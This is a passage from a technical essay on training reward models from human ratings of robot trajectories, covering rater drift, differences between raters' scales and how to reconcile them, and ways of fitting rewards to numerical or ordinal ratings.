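More ratings don't solve this. Kharyal and colleagues show that their ranking method can still learn the right order from noisy ratings, as long as better trajectories get higher ratings on average. A changing context can break this condition. The reward model also influences which clips the rater sees next, which creates a feedback loop. Casper and colleagues point out that behaviour whose reward the model overestimates becomes more common in the data, while behaviour whose reward it underestimates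 disappears. If the rater then adapts to what is common, they no longer see the clips that could correct their scale.

Medical researchers call a similar problem *response shift*. After months of exhausting treatment, a patient may use "mild" for tiredness they would once have called "severe". A common check is to ask patients after treatment to rate again how they felt before it. They have to do this from memory, whereas a clip rater can watch the old clip again.

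There is little direct evidence of how large these shifts are in trajectory ratings. In the user study by Kharyal and colleagues, people often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns. The researchers interpret this as evidence of preferences that the task's reward function doesn't include, but context effects could produce the same pattern. Showing copies of the same clip after good attempts and after bad ones could help tell the two apart. If ratings were as noisy as in the button study by Yu and colleagues, detecting a difference of 0.7 points would take about 33 copies after good attempts and 33 after bad ones. That is too many for one clip, but they could be spread over a dozen clips.

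### Fixing the context before and during rating

Practice clips can show the rater the full range of behaviour before the real ratings start. Kharyal and colleagues let their eight participants rate as many practice clips as they liked for this purpose. Nobody seems to have compared trajectory ratings with and without such practice, but Parducci's formula can be used to estimate its effect. If the rater has also seen one attempt with a return of 0 and one with a return of 10, the formula gives the attempt with a return of 6 a rating of 7.2 in the early group and 4.7 in the late group. The difference between the groups falls from 7.1 points to 2.5. Some difference remains because the practice clips give both groups the same range but don't even out how often each group sees good and bad attempts. Practice also requires a clip of a good attempt before the agent can produce one, and raters may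 forget the practice clips.

Clear instructions may help raters keep the examples in mind. According to research that Stewart and colleagues review, people rely more on a long-term standard when instructions encourage it or when there are long pauses between items. However, long pauses make rating slower, and this research used simple stimuli.

Rating clips in random order removes the shifting context if all the clips exist before rating begins. Kharyal and colleagues recorded an agent's 1,000 attempts at one task and 1,500 at another, and drew the clips at random from the whole recording. This method requires offline training. In online training, a researcher can only shuffle the clips within each batch, so the context still shifts from batch to batch.

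Shuffling also doesn't remove the influence of the previous clip. It turns a consistent bias into random noise, which a reward model can average out with enough data. There might be more of this noise than with a smoother order, since an experiment by Luce and colleagues found that people told neighbouring tones apart better when successive tones were similar. (The finding by Brown, Marley and Lacouture that accuracy increases after large jumps makes this uncertain.)

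Mixing old trajectories with new ones keeps the early behaviour in the rater's memory during online training. In the example, showing all four poor attempts alongside the good ones raises the late rating of the attempt with a return of 6 from 2.9 to 6.1, but half the rating time then goes to old clips. Adding only the attempt with a return of 0 raises the rating to 5.0, so a few very bad clips may give most of the benefit. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues mixed repeated trajectories into their robot study to check consistency, not to hold the context steady.

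### Correcting the ratings afterwards

Re-rating replaces the 10 that the rater gave early in training with a rating from the current context, whereas mixing in old clips leaves it unchanged. Liu and colleagues let users revise old scores of whole attempts but didn't test how much this helped against shifting standards. At the pace of White and colleagues' participants, re-rating 100 clips takes about seven minutes, and the rater may need to repeat it whenever the agent has clearly improved. High ratings from early in training are the most likely to reward bad behaviour, so it makes sense to start with those. It's also worth keeping the old ratings, because the difference between old and new shows how far the standard has moved.

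Another option is to let the fitting procedure estimate the shift. The simplest version adds a time term to the predicted rating $\hat y$ of trajectory $\tau_i$ at time $t_i$:

$$\hat y_i = a\,\hat G(\tau_i) + b(t_i).$$

Here $b$ falls if the rater becomes stricter. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) uses a term of this kind to let each Netflix user's general level of ratings change over time. That works well for films because many people rate the same film at different times. In online training, time and quality increase together, so a fall in $b$ can hide an improvement in $\hat G$, and the data can't separate the two. Separating them requires repeated reference trajectories, which take up rating time. Even then, a single shift may not be enough. In the example, an extra point of return adds 2.1 points to the rating in the early group (returns between 2 and 3)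 but only about 1.5 in the late group (returns between 4 and 6), so $a$ would have to change over time too. No published work seems to have tested such a term on trajectory ratings.

*Decontaminating Human Judgments by Removing Sequential Dependencies* (Mozer, Pashler and colleagues, 2010) describes a statistical model that infers a person's real impressions from the whole series of ratings, accounting for the influence of earlier items. This reduced the error of people's judgements by more than 20%, but the task was to judge lengths, whose correct values the researchers knew, whereas nobody knows the correct value of a robot clip when the goal is a matter of taste.

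Subtracting the part of each rating that correlates with the previous rating is safe only if the clips came in random order. When a batch comes from one stage of training, neighbouring clips really are similar in quality, so the subtraction removes real differences along with the bias.

The scale can also change during training. Kharyal and colleagues merge the lowest classes as the agent improves and add a new one when a return falls outside the existing range. They justify this partly by citing response shift. After a merge, new ratings no longer teach the reward model which failures are worse, and the agent might need that information if it later gets into trouble. In their online experiments, a simulated rater based its ratings on the true returns, so it had no standards that could shift. Their human participants could extend the scale downwards, but they rated a fixed set of clips.

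Changeable classes also help only with changes the rater notices. A rater who sees the best attempt so far can ask for a new top class. But if their standard for a 6 has gradually risen over a hundred clips, they see no reason to change the scale, and the new 6s end up in the same class as the old ones.

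## Pooling ratings from different users

Two raters can each be consistent and still have different standards, so pooling their ratings can put a worse attempt ahead of a better one. For example, rater 2 gives attempt A a 5 and rater 1 gives attempt C a 4, which puts A ahead of C, although both raters would put C first. The button study by Yu and colleagues found significant differences between most pairs of raters.

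### Severity, range and shape

If $q_i$ is the quality of trajectory $i$, the rating that rater $j$ gives it is

$$y_{ij} = f_j(q_i) + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $f_j$ is the rater's rating function and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is a random error. Rating functions can differ in severity, in the range of points a rater uses, and in shape, which determines whether equal improvements add equal numbers of points. Rater 2 differs from rater 1 in severity (an average of 7.5 against 5) and range, while rater 3's function is curved instead of straight.

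The safest solution is to have every rater rate every trajectory and average the ratings. If each rater's ratings rise with quality, so does the average. For attempts A to F, the three raters' average ratings are 1.7, 2.7, 4.0, 5.3, 7.3 and 10, which is the right order. But the raters cover only a third as many trajectories as they would if they split the work.

Giving each trajectory to one randomly chosen rater is cheaper. With enough similar trajectories, the reward model learns roughly the same average function, and the differences between raters add noise. This only works if the assignment is random. If a lenient rater works in the first week of online training and a strict one in the third, the reward model can fit the difference between the raters only as a difference between early and late behaviour.

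### Rescaling each rater's ratings

The usual repair is to *standardise* the ratings, which means subtracting each rater's own average and dividing by their standard deviation. If all raters see all six attempts, the results are:

| Attempt | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters 1 and 2 | −1.46 | −0.88 | −0.29 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 1.46 |
| Rater 3 | −0.84 | −0.84 | −0.56 | −0.28 | 0.56 | 1.97 |

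Standardising removes differences in severity and range, so raters 1 and 2 now agree exactly. It doesn't change the shape of each rater's distribution, so rater 3's A (−0.84) is still slightly higher than rater 1's B (−0.88).

Standardising each rater's scores does more damage when raters see different material. Suppose rater 1 rates only A, B and C (0, 2 and 4) and rater 2 rates only D, E and F (8, 9 and 10). Both sets of ratings standardise to −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so A now ties with D, and C scores higher than E. The raw ratings had all six attempts in the right order, so standardising introduced the kind of error it was meant to remove.

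A person's average rating and range depend a lot on the answers they see. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. At the start of a conversation they rated answers from up to four models, and most people used more than half of the scale, with ratings centred near the middle. They then continued with their favourite model and rated pairs of its answers. These ratings were mostly high and close together. Someone who saw only the later ratings would think the same people were lenient raters who used a narrow range.

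The PRISM scores also cluster at 1 and 100, the ends of the slider, and at 50, its starting position. A 50 may mean that someone found an answer average or that they never moved the slider, and no rescaling can separate these two cases.

Standardising also requires enough ratings from each person. If a rater's ratings have a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of ten of them has a standard error of almost a point. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes John Langford, a program chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and found it mostly harmful. This may be because a conference reviewer scores only a few papers.

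Standardising worked better for Kreutzer and colleagues, whose students all rated translations from the same pool of 800. It raised agreement between the students from 0.23 to 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, a small but significant gain. The researchers then averaged the standardised ratings of each translation and trained a reward model on the averages. A translation system trained with this reward model improved from 27.0 to 28.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The researchers did not train a reward model on the raw ratings for comparison, so it isn't clear how much standardising contributed.

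*Min-max scaling* instead sets each rater's lowest rating to 0 and their highest to 1. It has the same weakness when raters see different material, and it depends entirely on those two ratings. If rater 2 once clicks 0 by accident, the 5 for attempt A becomes 0.5 instead of 0. *IKIWISI* (2025), a study of a tool for checking image-recognition models, subtracts each participant's average and then applies min-max scaling to everyone's ratings together. This removes differences in severity between raters but not differences in range. Rater 1's ratings would run from 0 to 1, and rater 2's only from 0.25 to 0.75.

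*Rank scaling* replaces each rating with its position among the rater's other ratings. It works however a rater stretches or compresses the scale, so rater 3 agrees with the others except for the tie between A and B. But it discards the sizes of the differences, which were a main reason for collecting ratings, and it also works only if raters see similar material.

A more cautious option is to compare ratings only with others by the same person. If rater 1 gave B a 2 and C a 4, the reward model has to predict a higher return for C than for B, but it doesn't have to rank rater 1's C below rater 2's A. This is valid as long as each rater's scores rise with quality, even if raters see different trajectories. However, it loses the absolute levels and the sizes of the differences, as ordinary comparisons do.

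### Estimating each rater's thresholds

Instead of rescaling the ratings first, a researcher can estimate the rating functions and the qualities together. Test designers have models for this because they face the same problem with exams that several people mark. In the *graded response model*, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, each point on the scale has a threshold. With separate thresholds for each rater, the probability of a rating of at least $k$ is

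$$P(y_{ij} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j (q_i - b_{jk})}}.$$

The threshold $b_{jk}$ is the quality at which rater $j$ is as likely to give a rating of at least $k$ as a lower one, and $a_j$ measures how sharply the rater distinguishes qualities near a threshold. In the example, rater 1's threshold for a 5 lies between the qualities of C and D, rater 3's lies between D and E, and rater 2's lies at or below A. A severe rater has high thresholds, and a rater with a curved function has unevenly spaced ones.

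This flexibility is expensive, since a scale from 0 to 10 has ten thresholds per rater. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which goes back to Linacre (1989), needs only one number for each rater. For a single question about each trajectory, it is

$$\log \frac{P(y_{ij} = k)}{P(y_{ij} = k-1)} = q_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k,$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the rater's severity and the thresholds $\tau_k$ are the same for everyone. Quality is now on a log-odds scale, so it isn't the return itself.

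In this model, severity lowers some ratings more than others because the scale has ends. Suppose the thresholds are $\tau_k = \ln\frac{k}{11-k}$, which makes the expected rating $10/(1+e^{-(q_i-\alpha_j)})$, and a rater with a severity of 0 averages 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on the six attempts. A rater with a severity of 1.39 then averages 0, 0.6, 1.4, 2.7, 5 and 10. These averages are close to rater 3's actual ratings, so strictness alone may explain their seemingly odd shape. The model can't reproduce rater 2's ratings, because A's expected rating stays at 0 however lenient the rater is.

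Researchers have recently applied the model to AI raters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) adds a term for the aspect of a summary being rated and fits people and language models separately. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) use social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness. They keep the comments' scores from the human ratings fixed and estimate only each language model's severity and the thresholds. The same method can add a new rater to an existing scale without changing anyone else's results.

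They also estimated a separate scale from the ratings of nine language models. The models' ratings mostly agreed on whether a comment called for violence (an alpha of 0.76), but the estimated thresholds for that question were out of order, so a higher answer didn't reliably correspond to a more hateful comment. High agreement between raters therefore doesn't show that the points on a scale work as intended.

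The standard models make assumptions that clip raters may violate. The many-facet model treats all raters as equally competent, as *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out. *Hierarchical rater models* separate a rater's severity from their ability to tell good work from bad. Someone who gives random ratings around 3 isn't strict, so adding points to their ratings doesn't help. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises the usual assumption that severity doesn't depend on the order in which a rater sees the material. That assumption is wrong if raters adapt as the agent improves.

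If two raters have rated none of the same trajectories, a statistical model can't put their ratings on a common scale from the ratings alone. Suppose rater 1 rates only trajectories A, B and C, and rater 2 rates only D, E and F. Adding 3 to the quality of D, E and F and 3 to rater 2's severity leaves every predicted rating unchanged, so we can't tell from the ratings whether rater 2 is lenient or saw better trajectories. A reward model links the raters weakly, because it predicts quality from the states and actions and must treat similar trajectories similarly. This helps if both raters saw some similar trajectories, but not if one saw only clumsy behaviour and the other only skilled behaviour.

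### Reference trajectories as links

Reference trajectories provide a much stronger link. If every rater rates B and E, those two ratings are enough to convert one straight-line rating function into another. Rater 1 gives them 2 and 8 and rater 2 gives them 6 and 9, so doubling rater 2's ratings and subtracting 10 puts them on rater 1's scale. Rater 2's 5 for attempt A becomes 0, which is below rater 1's 4 for C.

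Two references aren't enough for rater 3, who rates them 0 and 5. The straight line through these points turns rater 3's 10 for F into 14 and the 2 for D into 4.4 instead of 6. With three references (A, D and F) and straight lines between them, rater 3's rating of C becomes 3 instead of 4, and the rating of E becomes 7.5 instead of 8. B's correct rating can't be recovered, because rater 3 gave B the same rating as A. References should therefore cover the whole range of quality, including the middle.

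Random errors affect references too. At the noise level of the button study, the average difference between two raters over 16 references has a standard error of 0.5 points. That is small enough to detect the 2.5-point difference between raters 1 and 2, but estimating the shape of a rating function would require many more ratings or steadier raters. It is better if all raters rate the same references, because errors add up when raters are connected only by a chain. In a chain, rater 1 shares some references with rater 2, and rater 2 shares others with rater 3. Sachdeva and Boudol's collection has a common set of 70 comments with more than 200 ratings each, which its creators used to build the original scale.

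Survey researchers use *anchoring vignettes*, which are short descriptions of imaginary people, for a similar purpose. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans. Respondents also rated vignettes about people with different amounts of influence. When the researchers compared each person's answer with their own vignette ratings, the order of the two countries reversed.

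The simplest version of the method needs no assumption about the shape of the rating function. With B and E as vignettes, rater 2 rates A below B and rater 1 rates C between B and E, so C is better than A. But this version can't order two attempts rated by different people if both fall between B and E.

The method assumes that respondents rate themselves and the vignettes by the same standard, and that everyone understands the vignettes in the same way. The first assumption is more plausible for robot clips than for surveys, because a reference clip and a new clip are the same kind of thing, whereas people may judge themselves differently from strangers. The second fails if one rater thinks reference B is better than another rater thinks it is. A written vignette might still be useful early in training, when the agent hasn't produced a good attempt to use as a reference. For example, raters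 could score the description "the arm moves straight to the button and presses it within three seconds".

Even perfect links only make ratings consistent across raters. If every rater is lenient, the linked ratings will be lenient too, unless one of the references has a known quality.

### What remains without links

Wang and Shah proved that ratings are still slightly useful when there are no references, each rater rates one trajectory, and nothing is known about the rating functions except that they rise with quality.

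Wang and Shah consider two items and two raters, assigned at random so that each rates one item. No fixed rule for choosing the better item beats a coin flip for every possible pair of rating functions. Always choosing the item with the higher score fails if one rater's scores are always above the other's, since the choice then depends only on who rated which item. For any other fixed rule, they construct a case in which it does no better than a coin flip. Comparing average or median scores can't guarantee an improvement either, no matter how many raters there are.

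A rule that includes some randomness can. It chooses the item with the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1 + w(|y_1 - y_2|)}{2}, \qquad \text{for example with } w(x) = \frac{x}{1+x},$$

so it trusts large differences more than small ones. For attempts A and C with raters 1 and 2, there are two equally likely assignments. If rater 1 gets A and rater 2 gets C, the ratings are 0 and 7, and the rule correctly chooses C with a probability of 94%. If rater 1 gets C and rater 2 gets A, the ratings are 4 and 5, and it chooses C with a probability of only 25%. On average it is right 59% of the time, whereas always trusting the higher score is right 50% of the time. The rule works because the lenient rater's lead is larger when that rater has the better item. This holds for any two rating functions that rise with quality.

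Despite the guarantee, the rule is less accurate than trusting the higher score when both raters are perfectly calibrated. In a simulation by Wang and Shah, it made 25% fewer errors than guessing in that case, while trusting the higher score would have made none. When one rater was too generous, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than guessing.

I would not expect anyone to train a reward model this way, and a project with regular raters has a better option.

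Hundreds of ratings from the same person, including some of shared references, reveal far more about that person's rating function than two isolated scores. The theorem matters mainly because it refutes the common belief that only the order of uncalibrated ratings carries information. It assumes that all raters agree on which item is better, and they may not.

### Different scales or different opinions

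In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to teach a robot the card game Set by scoring its moves from 1 to 10. The robot had to find the only three cards on the table that satisfied all four rules. Everyone had the same goal and gave correct moves almost full marks (9.87 on average), but they scored incorrect moves differently. The only detectable influence on seven people's scores was how many of the rules the chosen cards satisfied. For nine others, it was how many of the correct cards the robot had found. Both factors detectably affected the remaining 20 people's scores.

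Suppose the robot picks two of the correct cards but breaks all four rules, and then picks three wrong cards that satisfy three rules. People who count correct cards prefer the first move, and people who count satisfied rules prefer the second. Rescaling their scores can't make them agree, because it keeps each person's order. The difference also affected learning. When Georgiou and colleagues fitted a scoring rule to each person's scores and trained a separate model on each rule, the models' accuracy on new boards ranged from 3% to 100%. These scores were for single moves, but raters judging a whole trajectory have at least as many things to weigh, such as speed, smoothness and near misses.

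Opposite orders are thus the clearest sign of real disagreement, provided that they aren't just noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found 44 cases in the PRISM data in which the same person rated the same answer to the same prompt twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. These cases don't show how common such differences are, because the search was limited to differences of at least 15 points, but they do show that a large difference between two people need not reflect different opinions. At the noise level of the button study, two raters who agree completely would still differ by more than 4 points on about one clip in twenty. Researchers therefore need repeated ratings of the same references before they can call a difference a disagreement.

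Comparing raters' correlation with their intraclass correlation for absolute agreement is a quicker, rougher way to check whether they disagree or just use the scale differently. Differences in how harshly raters score, or in how much of the scale they use, lower absolute agreement but don't affect correlation. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), the absolute agreement of single raters who scored simulated consultations was only 0.53 to 0.57, while correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.57 to 0.92. Pairs with correlations near 0.92 mostly differed in how they used the scale, while noise or real disagreement must explain most of the difference within pairs near 0.57.

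If raters agree on the order but not on the spacing, it's impossible to tell why from the ratings alone. Rater 3 gives E a 5 and F a 10. Rater 3 may value the attempts exactly as rater 1 does but give high marks sparingly, or may think that anything short of perfection is worth little. Both explanations predict the same ratings, however many clips rater 3 sees, but they call for different training. In the first case, a policy that always produces D is better than one that produces A or F with equal probability. In the second case it is worse, and converting rater 3's ratings to rater 1's scale would replace rater 3's opinion with rater 1's.

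To separate the two explanations, the researcher could ask rater 3 to choose between robots that follow these two policies. If rater 3 chooses the one that always produces D, the low rating for D came from how rater 3 uses the scale. It also helps to ask about something measurable. If the rating is supposed to reflect how many seconds the robot wasted, there is a correct answer, and a rater who deviates from it has made an error rather than expressed a different opinion.

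### Comparing strength of preference between people

A person's choices between gambles can show how strong their preferences are relative to each other. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if someone's choices under risk meet certain consistency conditions, that person always chooses the option with the highest expected value of some *utility function* $u$. But $a u + b$ describes the same choices for any positive $a$ and any $b$, so utility is an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius, with an arbitrary zero and unit. Two people's choices therefore don't show how many units of one person's utility equal one unit of the other's.

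This matters as soon as several people have to share one robot. Suppose two users rate three policies:

| | Fast | Compromise | Gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| User 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Average rating | 7 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Average after min-max scaling | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

If user 2 hardly cares, the fast policy is the natural choice. If user 2 cares as much as user 1 but avoids extreme ratings, the compromise is better. The users' ratings and choices are the same in both cases.

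The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1938 that no observation could show whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, because nobody can look into their minds and measure it. On this view, people who make such comparisons are adding their own value judgement. John Harsanyi replied in 1955 that we make them all the time, by imagining ourselves in another person's position with that person's tastes, and that people are similar enough for this to be informative. Most of us are confident that a broken leg is worse for one person than a mild itch is for another. It is much harder to judge whether one user's annoyance at a slow robot exceeds another's unease about a fast one.

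One response is to give everyone an equal say instead of trying to measure whose preferences are stronger. Min-max scaling does this by giving each person the same distance between their best and worst options. The standard objection is that someone who barely cares about the result then counts as much as someone with a great deal at stake. *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) defends standardising, which equalises the variance instead. So when tastes differ, a researcher who rescales ratings to remove differences in scale use is also deciding how much each person's preferences count. It seems better to make that decision openly than to leave it implicit in the preprocessing code.

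Switching to comparisons does not avoid the problem. Kirk and colleagues say that slider ratings are less comparable between people than rankings are, but rankings are comparable only because they leave out how strong each preference is. Counting each person's ranking equally is still a decision about how much each person's preferences matter. There also isn't always a majority preference. Even the model that the American participants in PRISM chose most often had only a 45% chance of winning against the other models on the screen.

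### One reward model or one for each person

The main user studies of trajectory ratings avoided these problems because they didn't pool ratings from different users. White and colleagues ran their method separately for each participant, and Kharyal and colleagues trained five reward models per participant. Their results therefore show that a reward model can learn from one person's ratings, but don't show whether it can learn from several people's combined ratings.

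White and colleagues' method depends on having one rater. It places the boundaries between classes so that the reward model assigns the same share of clips to each class as the rater did. A strict rater who calls 70% of clips "bad" therefore gets a higher boundary than a lenient one. Pooling the ratings would lose this adjustment because everyone would share one set of boundaries. Giving each rater separate boundaries would restore it, as long as the raters saw similar clips.

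Training a separate reward model for each person avoids the calibration problem and the comparison of strengths, but each model has to learn the task from one person's ratings. For chatbots, the benefit of training separately seems to be small. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to try models trained on the earlier ratings. People preferred the models trained on PRISM data to a generic one, but a model adapted to each person's own ratings was only marginally better than one trained on everyone's. We can't conclude much from this about whether raw ratings can be pooled, because the training used pairs in which the same person preferred one answer to another, which had already removed differences in severity between raters.

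A first test with trajectories could use the ratings that Kharyal and colleagues published. Each participant rated 100 clips per task, drawn at random from the same recordings. A researcher could train one reward model on everyone's ratings with separate thresholds for each person, another on everyone's standardised ratings, and a third on one person's ratings alone, then check which best predicts that person's held-out ratings. The result would be rough, because each task had at most seven raters. If the pooled models did worse than the single-person model, even with separate thresholds, the likely reason would be real disagreement between raters.

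## Fitting the reward model to the ratings

Even when all the ratings come from one rater, so that there are no separate scales to reconcile, a fitting procedure has to turn each rating of a whole trajectory into rewards for single steps, and every procedure assumes something about the scale. The strongest assumption is that ratings are equally spaced numbers. A weaker one is that they are ordered classes whose boundaries the procedure can estimate from the data. The weakest is that a higher rating means a better trajectory. A method that assumes more can learn more from each rating, but it also copies more of the rater's habits into the reward.

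### Ratings as numbers

El Asri and colleagues treat a rating as the trajectory's return plus a random error. They describe each state by a list of $d$ features $\phi(s)$ and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these, $\theta^\top \phi(s)$. The return is then a weighted sum too, with the same weights:

$$\hat G(\tau) = \theta^\top \mu(\tau), \qquad \mu(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t).$$

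*Least squares* chooses the weights that minimise the average squared difference between ratings and predicted returns,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(y_i - \theta^\top \mu(\tau_i)\big)^2.$$

If the features only mark which state the agent is in, $\mu(\tau)$ is the number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted. Fitting the model means finding the reward per visit to each state that best explains the ratings. El Asri and colleagues warn against the shortcut of assigning the whole rating as a reward to the last state, because very different trajectories can end in the same state.

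They also prove that if the true reward has this form and the rater's errors average zero for every trajectory, the squared error of the learned rewards shrinks in proportion to $d/n$. Four times as many ratings therefore halve the typical error. The guarantee is weak if the trajectories are too alike. For example, if the arm both lifts and turns in every attempt, the ratings aren't enough to tell which movement earned the points.

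The simulations used 50 random tasks with 100 states each and returns between 0 and 10. The ratings were the returns plus errors with a standard deviation of 1, rounded to whole numbers. As the number of rated trajectories rose from 100 to 1,000, the resulting policies approached the optimal ones. Rounding hardly mattered, since it adds an error of only about 0.3 points. With 500 trajectories, results stayed good for small errors and got worse as the standard deviation rose towards 5.

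The researchers also gave the same trajectories, without ratings, to two algorithms that learn from demonstrations. With 500 trajectories, one algorithm matched the rating method only if the demonstrator had acted optimally in about 55% of the states, and the other only if the demonstrator had done so in about 80%.

Burchfiel and colleagues likewise minimise the distance between predicted and actual scores. They found that their method was robust to errors in the expert's scoring and that the learned reward also worked for a different agent in a new environment. But they proved that finding the policy whose trajectories would be most informative to score is strongly NP-hard, so a fast exact method probably doesn't exist.

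Random errors average out in a least-squares fit. The errors of a bent scale like rater 3's do not, because the rater makes the same ones every time. Suppose the button task has five stages, each worth 2 points of return, and attempts A to F complete 0 to 5 of them. If the reward model has a separate reward for each stage, it can reproduce the ratings of rater 3 (0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10) exactly:

| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
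|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reward fitted to rater 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

An agent trained on the fitted reward gets nothing for completing the first stage, so it has little to learn from early in training. As in the earlier example, it also wrongly prefers an even chance of A or F to a guaranteed D. Collecting more ratings from rater 3 would not correct these numbers.

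A simpler reward model does better here. If it must give all five stages the same reward, the least-squares fit is about 1.4 per stage. The predicted returns then have equal steps, and the agent prefers D. The bend is left as error in the fit. But reward models are usually neural networks, which are flexible enough to learn the bend.

Severity is easier to correct. Rater 2 gives 5 points even to attempt A, and adding a constant to the predicted return during fitting can account for those points. This works only if trajectories differ in length, because otherwise the constant has the same effect on predicted ratings as a small bonus for every step.

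### Keeping only part of the differences

Liu and colleagues also collect numerical scores, but they convert them into comparisons before fitting. Each pair of scored trajectories becomes a training example for the Bradley-Terry model, so 300 scores give 44,850 pairs, although these are far from independent. The training target for the probability that the higher-scored trajectory is better depends on the difference between the scores:

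$$1 - \frac{1}{2\,(|y_i - y_j| + \lambda)^2}, \qquad \lambda = 2.$$

A large difference should count as stronger evidence than a small one. The effect is weaker than the researchers' description suggests, however. They write that the target approaches 0.5 for similar scores, but with $\lambda = 2$ it never falls below 0.875 for two different scores. The last column shows the difference in return at which the Bradley-Terry model would predict each target:

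| Difference in score | Target probability | Matching difference in return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.944 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.969 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 5.7 |

A ten-point difference thus counts for only twice as much as a one-point difference. This helps with rater 3, whose step from E to F is five times as large as the step from C to D in the ratings but only 1.6 times as large in the targets. The true steps are equal. For a rater with equal steps, the same compression discards correct information. The simulated rater in the main experiments converted returns to scores linearly, so those experiments don't show how well the method handles a nonlinear scale.

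### Ratings as ordered classes

El Asri and colleagues did not assume equal steps between ratings when they worked with real people. Users had rated 1,734 dialogues with an automatic appointment service from 1 to 10. The researchers first fitted an *ordinal logistic regression*, which treats the ratings as ordered classes and predicts them from facts about the dialogue, such as its length and whether the user got a suitable appointment. They then used the regression to score simulated dialogues and applied least squares to the scores.

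The learned policy had a predicted rating of 8.45, compared with 8.27 for a hand-written policy. It shortened dialogues from 6.5 turns to 4.8, but a measure of task completion fell from 0.88 to 0.79. Whether this was an improvement depends on how much weight the regression gives to an extra turn relative to a worse appointment. The researchers didn't ask real users to rate the new policy.

A *cumulative-link model* can connect ratings to a reward model directly. It has the same form as the graded response model for pooling raters, with the predicted return as the quality and a single set of thresholds $b_k$. The probability of a rating of exactly 5 is the probability of at least 5 minus the probability of at least 6. Training adjusts the reward model and the thresholds together to make the actual ratings as probable as possible. For rater 3, the thresholds for 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 can all lie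 between the returns of E and F, so the five-point jump no longer requires a large difference in return.

If the thresholds can lie anywhere, the spacing of the returns has to come partly from the rater's inconsistency. If a rater often gives two trajectories the same rating or reverses their order, the model puts their returns close together. This assumes that the rater is equally precise at all levels of quality. The rest of the spacing comes from the steps that many trajectories share, which prevent their returns from varying independently.

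### Rating-based reinforcement learning

White and colleagues also use ordered classes, but they don't estimate the boundaries as separate parameters. They calculate them from how often the rater used each class:

1. The method adds up the predicted rewards of each rated clip and rescales these returns so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The rescaled return is $\tilde R$.
2. It sorts the clips by $\tilde R$ and places the boundaries so that each class contains as many clips as the rater put there.
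3. It computes the probability that each clip belongs to each class.
4. It adjusts the reward model to make the rater's actual choices more probable.

Suppose a rater calls three of ten clips "bad", four "neutral" and three "good", and the reward model currently gives them rescaled returns of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.55, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The boundary between "bad" and "neutral" is halfway between the third and fourth returns, at 0.3, and the boundary between "neutral" and "good" is halfway between the seventh and eighth, at 0.7. The clips in each class may still differ from the ones the rater put there, which step 4 is meant to correct. The boundaries move as the reward model changes.

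With boundaries $B_0 = 0 \le B_1 \le \dots \le B_n = 1$, the probability of class $i$ is

$$Q(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R - B_i)(\tilde R - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{-k(\tilde R - B_j)(\tilde R - B_{j+1})}}.$$

The product in the exponent is negative only when $\tilde R$ lies between the class's own boundaries, so that class gets the highest probability. A larger $k$ makes the model more certain. The loss is the *cross-entropy*, which here is the sum of $-\log Q$ over all clips, taking for each clip the class that the rater chose. With boundaries at 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 and $k = 30$, the probabilities are:

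| Rescaled return | Bad | Neutral | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.959 | 0.041 | 0.000 |
| 0.50 | 0.015 | 0.971 | 0.015 |
| 0.65 | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.259 |
| 0.85 | 0.000 | 0.041 | 0.959 |
| 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

White and colleagues state that a class is most probable when the return lies at its midpoint. Kharyal and colleagues repeat this and criticise the method for pulling all the clips in a class towards the midpoint. That is right for the middle class in this example but wrong for the two outer ones. "Good" is most probable at a return of 1, not at its midpoint of 0.85, and "bad" is most probable at 0. Multiplying out the exponent shows why:

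$$-k(\tilde R - B_i)(\tilde R - B_{i+1}) = -k\tilde R^2 + k(B_i + B_{i+1})\tilde R - kB_iB_{i+1}.$$

The term $-k\tilde R^2$ is the same for every class, so it cancels in the fraction. The log-odds between two neighbouring classes are therefore a straight line in the return:

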